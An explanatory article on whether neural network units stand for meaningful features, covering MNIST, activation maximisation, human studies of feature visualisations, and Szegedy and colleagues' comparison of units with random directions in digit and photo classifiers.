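# Do the units of a neural network stand for meaningful features? Handwritten digits, random directions and the choice of axes

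## Units, directions and feature spaces

An artificial neural network is a function, built in layers, that turns one list of numbers into another. Each layer consists of units, which many papers call neurons, and each unit outputs a single number for any given input. Engineers choose the number of layers and units, and a training procedure then adjusts the network until its final outputs are mostly right. Engineers don't decide what the units in the middle layers measure, so people have to find out after training. They often take one unit at a time and look for a property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout, that increases the unit's output.

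Researchers have found many units that seem to respond to something we can name, but this may not make units special. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that random mixtures of units looked just as meaningful as single units. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, still treat it as an open question whether the individual units of language models, the networks behind chatbots, carry meaning. The best-known example in this debate uses handwritten digits, which also make it easiest to see what a unit is.

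### From pixels to activations

MNIST is a standard dataset of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced how its makers built it. The makers started from a larger American collection. Census Bureau employees had written one part of it and high-school students had written another, much harder part. The makers mixed the two so that the training and test images would be alike. They scaled each digit to fit a 20 × 20 pixel box, then placed it in a 28 × 28 frame with its centre of gravity in the middle.

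This preparation matters for claims that a unit responds to a round stroke near the top. In MNIST the top of one digit falls on roughly the same pixels as the top of another, so a fixed pattern of pixels can represent a stroke, which is not true of ordinary photographs. Yadav and Bottou attribute 4,999 of the 10,000 test images to 48 Census employees, so two test digits may look alike because the same person wrote them.

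A classifier for MNIST takes in the 784 pixel values of an image (28 × 28) and outputs ten numbers, one per digit. Its answer is the digit with the largest number. The example network in 3Blue1Brown's online lesson *But what is a Neural Network?* has two layers of 16 units each between the pixels and the outputs. These layers are called "hidden" only because they are neither input nor output.

Each unit in the first hidden layer has 784 weights, one for each pixel, and one extra number, its bias. To get the unit's output, multiply every pixel value by its weight, add up the products, add the bias, and put the total through a fixed function. The lesson uses the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. More recent networks tend to use ReLU, which replaces a negative total with 0 and leaves a positive one alone. The result is the unit's activation. The second hidden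 layer then does the same thing with the 16 activations of the first as its input, and the output layer does it once more with the activations of the second. In symbols, a layer that receives the list a produces the list

σ(Wa + b),

where W is the table of weights with one row per unit, b is the list of biases, and σ is the sigmoid or ReLU, which acts on each entry separately. The whole network has 13,002 weights and biases.

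Training sets the weights, and nothing in the training procedure requires units to detect edges. A person could make a unit respond to an edge in a particular spot by giving it positive weights on a short line of pixels there and negative weights just above and below the line.

### A layer as a space

For an input image x, φ(x) is the list of activations at one chosen layer. The function φ is the whole computation from the pixels to that layer, including any earlier layers. If the layer has n units, φ(x) has n entries, so n is 16 for either hidden layer of the example network.

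A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, which is called the layer's feature space. Every image is a point in this space, and a dataset is a cloud of points. The i-th coordinate of a point is the activation of unit i.

The geometry allows for measurements other than single coordinates. A direction is a vector v with one entry per unit, and the score of an image along v is the inner product

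⟨φ(x), v⟩ = φ₁(x)v₁ + φ₂(x)v₂ + … + φₙ(x)vₙ.

The score of an input x along a direction v is the sum of the activations in φ(x), each multiplied by the matching entry of v. Giving v length 1 puts scores along different directions on the same scale. The direction eᵢ has a 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else, so ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩ is just the activation of unit i. The directions e₁, …, eₙ together form the natural basis, which de Varda and colleagues call the native basis. A random direction has entries chosen by chance. It nearly always mixes all the units of the layer, some with a positive sign and some with a negative one.

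A layer with two units is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it receives images of a 9, a 6 and an 8, and that unit 1 responds to a loop at the top of the digit and unit 2 to a loop at the bottom. The following activations are invented.

| Image | φ(x) | Score on e₁ | Score on e₂ | Score on (e₁ + e₂)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 3.54 |
| 6 | (1, 5) | 1 | 5 | 4.24 |
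| 8 | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 5.66 |

The last column uses an equal mixture of the two units, divided by √2 to give it length 1. For the 8, the sum is (4 + 4)/√2, or about 5.66. From highest to lowest, the images rank 9, 8, 6 on e₁; 6, 8, 9 on e₂; and 8, 6, 9 on the mixture. The points have not moved, but each direction ranks a different image first. The 8 comes second on both units, so a person who looked only at the top image for each unit would never see it. The mixture also has a good description of its own, something like "loops at both ends", which neither unit measures.

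A rotation replaces all the axes at once instead of adding one new direction. It multiplies every φ(x) by an orthogonal matrix Q, a square table of numbers whose rows have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. In the example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new axes (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₂ − e₁)/√2. The 9 then has coordinates (3.54, −3.54), the 6 has (4.24, 2.83) and the 8 has (5.66, 0). All distances stay the same, so the 9 and the 6 are still √(4² + 5²), or about 6.40, apart. Multiplying by the transpose of Q restores the old coordinates exactly, so a rotation loses no information. But the meaning of each coordinate changes. The first used to measure a loop at the top and now measures loops in general. The second now measures whether the bottom loop outweighs the top one.

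Any analysis that uses only the distances between points therefore gives the same result for the natural basis and every rotation of it. De Varda and colleagues point out that this includes standard tools for comparing one network with another or with a brain. These tools can show that two systems arrange their inputs similarly, but not whether the unit axes matter.

Mixtures also deserve attention because the next layer computes them. Each unit in that layer first takes a weighted sum of this layer's activations, which is the inner product of φ(x) with the unit's row of weights. That row gives a direction in the feature space, and the direction rarely lies along a single coordinate axis.

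### Why anyone expected coordinates to mean something

In older computer vision, the features had meanings because people designed them. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes the traditional design as two modules. A feature extractor turned the image into a short list of numbers, and a classifier learned to sort those lists into categories. The classifier was often general-purpose. The extractor contained most of the knowledge about the task and usually took most of the design effort. It was often entirely hand-made, so people had to design a new one for each problem.

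A colour histogram is a simple example of hand-designed features. It counts how many pixels of an image fall into each of several colour ranges, and each count is one coordinate. A high red coordinate means there is a lot of red in the picture, which anyone can check in the code. Szegedy and colleagues use this example, along with features that record how brightness changes from one small patch to the next, to explain where the habit of inspecting single coordinates comes from. The natural basis of hand-designed features is special simply because somebody chose it. A classifier might do equally well with a rotated colour histogram, but a designer would not have picked a coordinate that adds some red to some blue and subtracts some green.

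LeCun and colleagues argued for letting the network learn its features directly from pixels, and that approach prevailed. A learned layer still outputs a list of numbers, as the old hand-designed extractor did, but no one has chosen what each number should represent. Training reduces the errors at the output, and the usual measure of error does not specify what any hidden unit should respond to. People who read a hidden unit as a feature were assuming something that was true by design in the old extractor but would have to be discovered in a learned layer.

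Introductory accounts of digit recognition make it seem natural to treat hidden units as feature detectors. 3Blue1Brown begins with the hope that some unit in the second hidden layer will respond to any loop near the top of the image, and that units in the first hidden layer will respond to the small edges that make up such a loop. *A simple network to classify handwritten digits*, from an online LibreTexts textbook, gives a hypothetical example in which four hidden units detect four pieces of a 0, so that all four together are evidence for a 0. It then warns that nothing forces the network to work this way.

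3Blue1Brown's follow-up lesson, *Analyzing our neural network*, supports the warning. The trained network classifies about 96% of new digits correctly, but its weights from the pixels to the first hidden layer look almost random, with a few loose blobs instead of edges. This is limited evidence, since it comes from one very small network, judged by eye, and only from the first layer of weights. Those weights are easy to inspect because each one belongs to a pixel, so they can be laid out as a picture. Still, this is a working digit classifier whose units do not detect edges as predicted.

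Researchers had more success interpreting units in other networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), cites 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton that found interpretable features in the units of a trained network, even though the network spread its concepts over many units. In the 2010s, researchers found edge detectors in the early layers of image networks, and units in text networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. The survey describes this early work as largely manual and qualitative. People examined units one by one and reported what they saw. Their reports establish that interpretable units exist, but they are poor evidence of how common such units are, and no evidence of whether mixtures of units would have seemed as interpretable if inspected the same way.

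In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe an ideal image classifier in which each unit fires for only one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Some units in the networks they had studied come close to this ideal, but many do not. Units that respond to a single feature appear to be rare in large language models.

### Three claims about units

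"This unit detects loops" can mean several things, and much of the confusion in this area comes from treating evidence for one meaning as evidence for another.

On the weakest reading, the ten test images that excite the unit most, meaning those with the highest values of ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, share a property that a person can see. This claim covers only ten images out of 10,000, and nobody seriously disputes that it holds for many units. Szegedy and colleagues themselves show rows of digits for single units in which the shared strokes are easy to see.

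A much stronger reading is that the unit's value tracks one factor of variation over its whole range. A loop detector's value would be high for clear loops, middling for half-closed ones and low for digits without any, regardless of stroke thickness or slant. A layer in which every coordinate tracks its own factor in this way is a disentangled representation. The top ten images cannot establish this reading, because a unit might give its ten highest values to digits with a loop at the top but mostly follow stroke thickness among the other 9,990. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on methods for picturing what units respond to, recommends looking at examples from across the whole spectrum of activations because the most extreme examples may show only one facet of what a unit responds to.

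The comparative claim is that the unit axes are better than other axes for finding such properties. It compares the directions eᵢ, as a group, with random directions judged by the same standard. The claim can be false even if every unit passes the test of the top ten images, because random directions might pass just as often. It can also be true when most units are hard to interpret. As De Varda and colleagues point out, a unit that responds to several unrelated things may still favour some kind of information more strongly than a random mixture of units would.

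Researchers disagree about whether units are more interpretable than random directions. Szegedy and colleagues found no such advantage in the higher layers of the networks they examined, and concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) scored units in image networks by how well they matched labelled visual concepts such as colours, materials and objects, and found the units more interpretable than an equally powerful random basis. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a paper on how to check whether a direction really matches a concept, still lists the opposing findings side by side. On Elhage and colleagues' account, the answer may depend on the layer, because only some layers encourage features to line up with the units.

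The answer affects which methods researchers should use. If the axes are arbitrary, de Varda and colleagues note, studying individual units reveals nothing that studying random directions would not, and only methods that work with directions or larger subspaces make sense. But if the axes are special, methods that ignore them discard real structure. A set of striking units cannot settle the question without a comparison set made in the same way from random directions.

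## Reading a unit from the images that excite it

To picture what a unit or a random direction responds to, researchers search a dataset for the images that excite it most or build a new image that excites it even more.

### Searching for an image and building one

To find a unit's top-activating images, we run every image in the dataset through the network, record the unit's activation for each, and take the few images with the highest activations. For a direction v, we sort the images by the score ⟨φ(x), v⟩ instead.

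The images that excite a unit are hard to interpret. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) pointed out that it is unclear how many images to keep, or how to combine them into one description. Sometimes only part of an image causes the high activation, and it isn't easy to see which part. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) give the example of a unit that activates strongly for a picture of a bird on a branch. The cause may be the bird or the branch. A photograph of the same branch without the bird would help, but the dataset may not contain one.

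Erhan and colleagues therefore dropped the dataset and searched among all possible images, a method they named activation maximisation. Write hᵢ(x) for the weighted sum plus bias that unit i computes before its sigmoid. The method looks for

x* = arg max hᵢ(x), over all images x with ‖x‖ = ρ,

which means the image with the largest hᵢ among those of a fixed norm ρ. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. The search goes like this:

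1. Start from noise, giving each pixel a random value between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient ∂hᵢ/∂x, which records for each pixel how much hᵢ would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.
3. Take a small step along the gradient, replacing x with x + ε ∂hᵢ/∂x, where ε sets the size of the step.
4. Rescale the whole image so that its norm equals the average norm of the images in the dataset.
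5. Repeat from step 2 until hᵢ has almost stopped rising.

This method uses the same kind of calculation as training a network, but it changes the image and keeps the weights fixed.

For a unit in the first layer, we can work out by hand which image of norm ρ excites it most. The unit's total is hᵢ(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b, where w is its list of weights, so the gradient is w for every image. If θ is the angle between w and x, then ⟨w, x⟩ = ‖w‖ρ cos θ, which is largest when x points the same way as w. The best image is therefore ρw/‖w‖, a picture of the unit's weights. The norm has to be fixed because otherwise doubling every pixel value would double ⟨w, x⟩, and the search would never end.

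In deeper layers the gradient changes with the image, because the signal passes through a sigmoid at every layer. The search can then stop at a local peak, an image that no small change improves even though a better one exists. Searches from two random starts may end at different images, and it would be hard to say which one represents the unit.

### The digit pictures of 2009

Erhan and colleagues expected this problem, so they ran the search from nine random starts for each unit and kept the image with the highest activation. They studied two kinds of network, each with three hidden layers. In a deep belief net, each layer learns in turn to model the patterns in the output of the layer below, and the trained network can also run backwards to generate images. In a stacked denoising autoencoder, each layer receives a corrupted copy of its input and learns to restore the original.

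Their digit data was an extended version of MNIST, with 2.5 million training images that a program made by randomly stretching and bending digits. They also used 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 × 12 pixels. The digit pictures they published come from networks trained without labels, although they used classification error to choose settings such as the number of units. They report similar observations after training with labels.

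Most of the nine starts led to roughly the same picture and reached similar activations. This surprised the researchers, since a third-layer unit's response is not mathematically guaranteed to have a single peak. They concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or the units' responses to this kind of data do have one dominant peak.

The pictures became more complicated with depth. Earlier work had found that the first-layer weights in networks for digits often look like stroke detectors. Erhan and colleagues thought the third-layer patterns looked interpretable and quite complex, and some resembled pseudo-digits. On the natural patches, they found units for corners in the autoencoder's second and third layers.

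They also checked whether each picture was specific to its unit. They fed the picture made for unit i back into the network and recorded the activation of every unit j, adjusting for units that respond strongly to almost everything. The highest values mostly fell where i and j were the same. This is better evidence than attractive pictures alone, because it rules out one generic pattern exciting the whole layer. But they tested only individual units. A mixture of units also has an image that excites it most, and they didn't check whether those images would have been any less stable or striking.

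Their second technique works only for the deep belief net. They clamped one unit to 1, let the network settle by sampling back and forth between that unit's layer and the one below, and passed the result down to the pixels. This produces a set of images that the network associates with the unit being on. On digits, the samples for each second-layer unit seemed to fall into one or two groups, and their average looked like a digit or like two digits on top of each other. For the same network, activation maximisation gave something closer to parts of images. The authors suggest that the parts may describe the unit more accurately, since many other units also help to produce a complete digit.

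A third technique, from earlier work by other researchers, adds up the weight pictures of the layer below in proportion to how strongly each connects to the unit. It leaves out the sigmoids, and its pictures seemed to show only parts of what activation maximisation found. Erhan and colleagues say they had no objective measure for comparing the three sets of pictures and judged them by eye.

The methods failed when the patches grew from 12 × 12 to 20 × 20. Different starting points no longer led to the same picture, and the clamped samples fell into so many groups that their average was meaningless. The researchers suspected that the methods had worked earlier because MNIST and small patches are simple. The single clear picture for each digit unit is therefore partly due to the simplicity of digits, and it is a poor guide to what units do in networks for larger images.

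### From digits to photographs

Researchers nevertheless went on to interpret units using photographs. Le and colleagues (2012) reported units that responded to faces and to cats. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) and Girshick and colleagues (2013) illustrated the units of image classifiers with the parts of photographs that excited them most. Yosinski and colleagues (2015) used both real photographs and synthetic images built by activation maximisation. According to Nguyen and colleagues, studying a unit through the nine images that excited it most was common practice by 2019.

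Nguyen and colleagues mention a face unit, studied by Yosinski and colleagues, that turned out to respond to lion faces as well as human ones. If the nine images that excited it most had all shown human faces, "human face detector" would have seemed a good label.

Synthetic images have a different problem, because plain activation maximisation in a network for photographs often produces an image that looks like fine-grained noise. Nguyen and colleagues show one that a classifier labels "bell pepper", though no person would. To get recognisable pictures, researchers maximise a(x) − R(x), where a(x) is the activation and R(x) is a penalty. The penalty might be large when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, which favours smooth images. Other methods blur the image slightly at every step, or shift and rotate it so that only patterns that still excite the unit after being moved can build up.

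The most realistic pictures in the survey come from a separate network that has learned to generate natural-looking images from a code of 4,096 numbers. The search adjusts the code instead of the pixels. This makes the images much easier to read, but the generator can only produce the kinds of images it has learned to make, so a realistic pepper reflects the generator's training as well as what excites the unit.

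An image made to excite one unit can also excite others, though this mostly didn't happen with the digits. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image made for the "hartebeest" output is likely to excite the "impala" output too, because the two antelopes look alike. One remedy is to maximise the unit's share of the activity in its layer instead of its raw activation.

### Can people predict what a unit will do?

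For about a decade, people judged these pictures mostly by looking at them. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) devised a test of them in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. If the pictures explain a unit, someone who has studied them should be able to predict how it responds to a new photograph.

The researchers used GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A convolutional network applies the same small detectors at every position in an image. The researchers took one detector's average output over all positions as the activation of one unit. Each participant saw nine images that excited the unit strongly and nine that excited it least. The participant then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, and had to pick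 the one with the higher activation, so guessing would be right half the time.

A year later, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task in the same network. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering part of the image. They placed the patch where it reduced the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the unit more. Fifty people took part in each condition.

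| Images shown as explanation | Choosing between two photographs (Borowski and colleagues) | Choosing between two covered copies (Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs from the dataset | 92% | 66–67% |

Both kinds of image helped people with the first task, but ordinary photographs helped more and also made people faster and more confident. This surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included photographs only as a baseline. Experts did no better than lay participants, and units the team had picked for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones. When people saw only one strongly activating image instead of the full set, accuracy fell to 73% for a photograph and about 65% for a synthetic image.

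The second task is closer to the problem of the bird and the branch, and here the pictures help little. Participants who see no explanation are already right 60% of the time, because covering the main object in a photograph usually lowers the activation. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible gives 63%. Mixing photographs with synthetic images didn't help, and neither did blurring everything except the most important patch. The two authors who tried the task did only slightly better than the crowdworkers. Picking the right photograph seems to require much less knowledge of the unit than picking the right part of a photograph.

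A synthetic image made to excite a unit can be completely unrelated to what the unit responds to in photographs, even though synthetic images were supposed to be better at isolating causes, since they need not contain the branch along with the bird. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by altering networks so that activation maximisation produced pictures of their choosing. In one of these networks, accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than half a percentage point. Nobody expects ordinary training to produce such a mismatch.

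Geirhos and colleagues report a milder problem in unaltered networks, where synthetic images mostly excite different units on their way through the layers than natural images do. They also prove that nobody can guarantee that synthetic images are reliable without already knowing a good deal about the network. They still consider the method useful for exploring a network. But a synthetic image alone seems weak evidence for what a unit does with the images it normally receives.

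### Away from the most exciting images

The 92% comes from the easiest version of the task, with new photographs from the two extremes of a unit's range. Borowski and colleagues chose these photographs to find the best that people could do. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, also tested less extreme photographs. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine networks, with about 30 people judging each unit.

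With photographs as explanations, people scored around 80% on the easy version for all nine networks. The newest designs did no better than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. For two of the networks, the researchers then drew the new photographs from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the top. In MNIST's test set, that would mean replacing the first-ranked digit with roughly the hundredth out of 10,000. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as explanations and fell almost to chance with synthetic images. It fell again at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

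The researchers looked for a second peak in the activations and didn't find one. A second peak could have meant that the unit responded to one feature at its highest activations and another lower down, which would have made the harder test unfair. The values tapered off smoothly, so it's reasonable to expect similar behaviour at the 99th percentile and at the top. Descriptions that fit these units' top images therefore described the units poorly, even for photographs that excited them more than 98% of the others did.

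A later experiment suggests that even the easy scores are too high. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, around place 25,000 out of 50,000. These images should give almost no information about what excites the unit, so participants should have been guessing, but they scored 60.0% on the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32.

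Participants were probably working by elimination. The least exciting images were still on the screen, so a participant who noticed that they all showed corn could reject the new photograph with corn in it. This also affects comparisons between networks. The 2023 study put ResNet-50 ahead of ViT-B/32, at 83% to 80%. Colin and colleagues calculate that ViT-B/32 is ahead when each network is measured from its own baseline, with a gain of 27 points to 23.

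Colin and colleagues designed two tests that participants could not answer by eliminating options. Participants studied a feature's pictures and then either clicked where they thought the feature was active in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. The features were directions found by sparse autoencoders, models trained to rebuild a layer's activations by combining a few directions from a large learned set. They chose these directions over single units because single units often respond to several unrelated things.

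People did well at clicking, with median scores for the six networks ranging from 71 to 86 on a scale where 50 is chance. DINOv2, a widely used network that learned from images without labels, scored lowest, and people's descriptions of its features agreed least. Yet participants were slightly more confident when describing DINOv2's features than those of any other network, which suggests that pictures can make people confident in a wrong idea of a feature.

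This is a reason for caution about studies that measure only how clear the pictures are. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2026 paper on generating such pictures, four people and two AI models rated sets of synthetic images for 100 sparse-autoencoder features and gave the paper's new method the highest scores for a clear shared meaning. The ratings help in choosing between ways of making pictures, but that part of the study did not test whether the raters could predict a feature's response to a photograph.

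### Replacing the participants

Human experiments cost too much to cover a whole network. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look to people. Let E⁺ be the set of strongly activating images, E⁻ the set of weakly activating ones, and s(q, E) the average similarity of a new photograph q to the images in a set. For a pair of new photographs, q⁺ with a high activation and q⁻ with a low one, the probability of a correct choice is

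p = σ(α[(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))]),

where σ is the sigmoid and α is a constant that the researchers set to match human scores. The expression in square brackets is large when q⁺ resembles the strong images more than the weak ones and q⁻ does not. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such pairs.

The score correlates at 0.80 with human accuracy on the units of the 2023 study, close to the most that the noise in the human data allows. To test the score on new data, the researchers picked the units with the highest and lowest scores in two networks and recruited 236 new participants. These participants did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones.

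They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower. This relationship with accuracy may depend on the measure. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which uses different automated measures, reports that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks are usually harder to interpret.

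In their 2024 study, Zimmermann and colleagues scored the units of a ResNet-50 throughout its training and also before it, when the weights were still random. The untrained units already scored above chance. Their top images suggested that they depended heavily on colour, which is enough to make one set of photographs look different from another. So a unit's top images can visibly belong together before the network has learned anything.

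The earlier experiments with participants do not fill this gap, because they showed people images for units and never for random mixtures of units. The 2023 study explicitly assumes that features lie along the unit axes. It takes the better-than-chance scores as a sign that this assumption is not entirely misguided, but acknowledges that features could still be spread across many units. The automated score works for any direction in the feature space, so comparing units with random mixtures would take fairly little effort. In a first exploratory test, the 2024 study compared the units of one layer with the directions from two kinds of sparse autoencoder and found no systematic difference.

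## The digit experiment: round strokes in units and in random directions

Szegedy and colleagues compared units with random mixtures of units by eye in 2013, first on handwritten digits and then on photographs. The comparison takes up one short section of a paper better known for adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies after changes too small for people to notice. Two of the paper's seven authors had helped establish the practice they were now questioning. Dumitru Erhan was the lead author of the 2009 work on activation maximisation, and Rob Fergus had illustrated units with the photographs that activated them most.

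They argue that such work assumes the units of the last feature layer form a "distinguished basis", a set of axes that is especially useful for extracting meaning. Their experiment applies the same analysis to random axes to test whether the units are any more useful for this.

### The procedure

The first step is the usual method. Take a set I of held-out images, which come from the same source as the training images but played no part in training. For unit i, find

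x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, over all images x in I.

The researchers also accept images that come close to the maximum, and they print the winners side by side in a row. The second step replaces the unit's direction eᵢ with a random direction v:

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩, over all images x in I.

The digit experiment used the MNIST test set as the image set I, so every picture in the rows is one of 10,000 real handwritten digits, not an image built by gradient ascent. Szegedy and colleagues report that the images for any random direction share properties about as easy to interpret as those shared by the images for a unit.

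The paper specifies only that v is random. Its length doesn't affect the ranking of the images, since doubling v doubles every score, but the distribution of its entries does. If the entries can be positive or negative, an image scores highly when some units are active and others are not. If they are all positive, the top images are mostly those that strongly activate the whole layer, so different random directions will tend to give the same images.

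It is unclear which network the experiment used. Szegedy and colleagues call it a convolutional network trained on MNIST, but their list of MNIST models contains no convolutional network. It contains fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from the whole layer below, and a classifier trained on top of an autoencoder. In the half of the paper on adversarial examples, they write that they do not yet have results for convolutional models on MNIST. This doesn't strictly contradict the earlier section, because the remark is about adversarial examples. They may have left a network off the list, or "convolutional" may be a mistake.

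The paper doesn't describe the network behind the digit rows in enough detail for anyone to rebuild it. The researchers leave out the layer sizes, the strength of the penalty on large weights and the error rate on test digits. They give all of these for the fully connected networks in the other half of the paper, which have two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units and test error rates of 1.64% and 1.54%. They also don't name the layer they inspected, but the introduction refers to the last feature layer, which suggests that it was the one just before the outputs.

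The type of network affects how we should interpret the results. In a convolutional layer, each unit receives input from one patch of the image, so a unit might respond to a stroke at the top of the digit because its patch is there. In a fully connected layer, each unit can receive input from the whole image, so a stronger response to strokes at the top would have to come from its learned weights.

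### Eight rows of digits

The researchers show four rows of images for units and four for random directions, and caption each row with what its images share. The order within each column below does not matter.

| Single units | Random directions |
|---|---|
| Lower round stroke | Upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke |
| Upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke | Lower left loop |
| Left, upper round stroke | Round top stroke |
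| Diagonal straight stroke | Right, upper round stroke |

A reader couldn't tell from these captions alone which ones describe units and which describe random directions. For example, one unit has a round stroke at the upper left, and one random direction has a round stroke at the upper right. The random directions don't need longer or stranger descriptions than the units do. You might expect them to if each unit measured one simple thing and a random direction mixed many of those things together.

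One caption in each column joins two strokes with "or". This could mean that some images in the row have one stroke and the rest have the other. It could also mean that the images have both strokes and the researchers couldn't tell which one mattered, the same problem as with the bird and the branch. People usually write a 2 with a round stroke at the top and a straight one at the bottom, and a 5 the other way round, so a row of 2s would have both strokes in the unit's caption, and a row of 5s would have both in the random direction's.

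On the first reading, the "or" makes the caption much easier to satisfy. If ordinary handwriting is judged generously, every digit except 5 and 6 has either a round stroke at the top or a straight one at the bottom, so ten test digits drawn at random would all fit the caption with a probability of about 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Only about half the digits (0, 2, 3, 8 and 9) have a round stroke at the top, so the chance that ten random digits all have one is about 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. These figures understate the chance of finding some caption that fits ten random digits, because the person who writes it has already seen the images and can choose among many possible strokes.

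Even so, luck is unlikely to explain the six captions that name a single stroke, provided that every image in those rows has that stroke. Units and random directions both seem to pick out digits that are more alike than digits chosen at random, but we can't tell from this whether one does it better than the other.

The captions also describe strokes rather than digits, although the two are hard to separate. A direction whose top images were all 6s would produce a row with a clear lower round stroke, and so would a direction that responded to round strokes at the bottom of any digit. The caption "lower round stroke" fits both, but only the second direction is a stroke detector in the usual sense.

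### The same test on photographs

Szegedy and colleagues then repeated the experiment with AlexNet, a convolutional network that Krizhevsky and colleagues had built to classify ImageNet photographs, using the ImageNet validation set as the held-out set.

The researchers' captions for four units are white flowers, postures, round and spiky flowers, and round green or yellow objects. Their captions for four random directions are white and spread flowers, white dogs, spread shapes, and dogs with brown heads. One unit and one random direction thus have almost the same caption. The researchers judged that the rows looked meaningful for both the units and the random directions.

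These captions vary more in quality than those for the digits. "Dogs with brown heads" is specific enough to check against a new photograph, but it is hard to say which photographs "postures" or "spread shapes" would rule out. Each kind of direction has one vague caption, so again neither has better captions than the other.

The repeat used photographs, which are less uniform than MNIST digits, so the tidy preparation of the digits isn't the only reason random directions look meaningful. But the repeat has the same design as the original and relies on the same kind of judgement, so any bias in choosing or describing the rows could affect both.

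Szegedy and colleagues also used a third network, QuocNet, in their work on adversarial examples. It had learned without labels from about 10 million YouTube images, and Le and colleagues had reported units in it for faces and cats, which were among the most famous units of the time. Szegedy and colleagues show no rows of images for QuocNet's units or for random mixtures of them, so they leave open whether a random direction in it would also have responded to faces and cats.

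### From the rows to the conclusion

The argument goes from the rows to a claim about where a network keeps its meaning:

1. People who interpret single units assume that the units are a special set of axes.
2. The images that most excite a unit share a property that a person can see.
3. The images that score highest along a random direction also share such a property, and it is about as easy to see.
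4. So the units are no better than random axes for inspecting what φ(x) contains.
5. This casts doubt on the idea that networks disentangle the factors of variation in their input and give each factor its own coordinate.
6. The meaning therefore seems to lie in the space of activations as a whole and not in the individual units.

Szegedy and colleagues word most of these steps cautiously. They write that the rows "suggest" the fourth step and "put into question" the idea in the fifth, and in the introduction they place the bulk of the semantic information, rather than all of it, in the space as a whole. They make a stronger claim in the abstract, where they report finding "no distinction" between units and random mixtures using various methods of analysis, although the section on units reports only one method, looking at top images.

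The argument depends mostly on the third step, which makes two claims. The first is that random directions can give readable rows, and the rows shown support this well. The second is that random directions do so as often and as clearly as units, and eight rows of digits and eight of photographs are very little evidence for that. The fourth step depends on the second claim. If nearly all units but only half of random directions gave readable rows, units would be the better axes to inspect, even though it would still be easy to find four good random directions.

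The fifth step would be doubtful even if the rates were equal. The invented layer with two loop detectors was disentangled by design, yet the equal mixture of its units had a good description too. We should expect readable mixtures from some perfectly disentangled layers, so finding them can't show that a layer isn't disentangled. But it does mean that the readable rows of single units are no longer a reason to believe the layer is disentangled, because random directions give readable rows too.

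The last step can be read in a weak or a strong sense. The weak sense is true of every network, because the next layer can use any mixture of the units. The strong sense is the interesting one, that no set of axes stands out for any purpose. But the experiment tests only one purpose, finding images that a person can describe.

Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that top images can show what φ treats as alike within one small part of the data, but not how it behaves elsewhere. This limit applies equally to units and random directions.

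In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, the statistician Cosma Shalizi took the result as good news for a view popular in the early 1990s, that a neural network spreads each concept over many units. On this view, no single unit stands for "white flower", just as no single brain cell stands for your grandmother. He also thought the result made no difference to engineering, since a classifier works equally well whether or not its units stand for features we can name.

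### The comparison with word vectors

Szegedy and colleagues support their conclusion with a result about language from Mikolov and colleagues, who studied word vectors. These are lists of numbers that a model learns for words from the text they appear in. In the famous example, which Elhage and colleagues cite with a caveat, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives the vector for "queen". Elhage and colleagues also mention similar arithmetic in networks that generate images.

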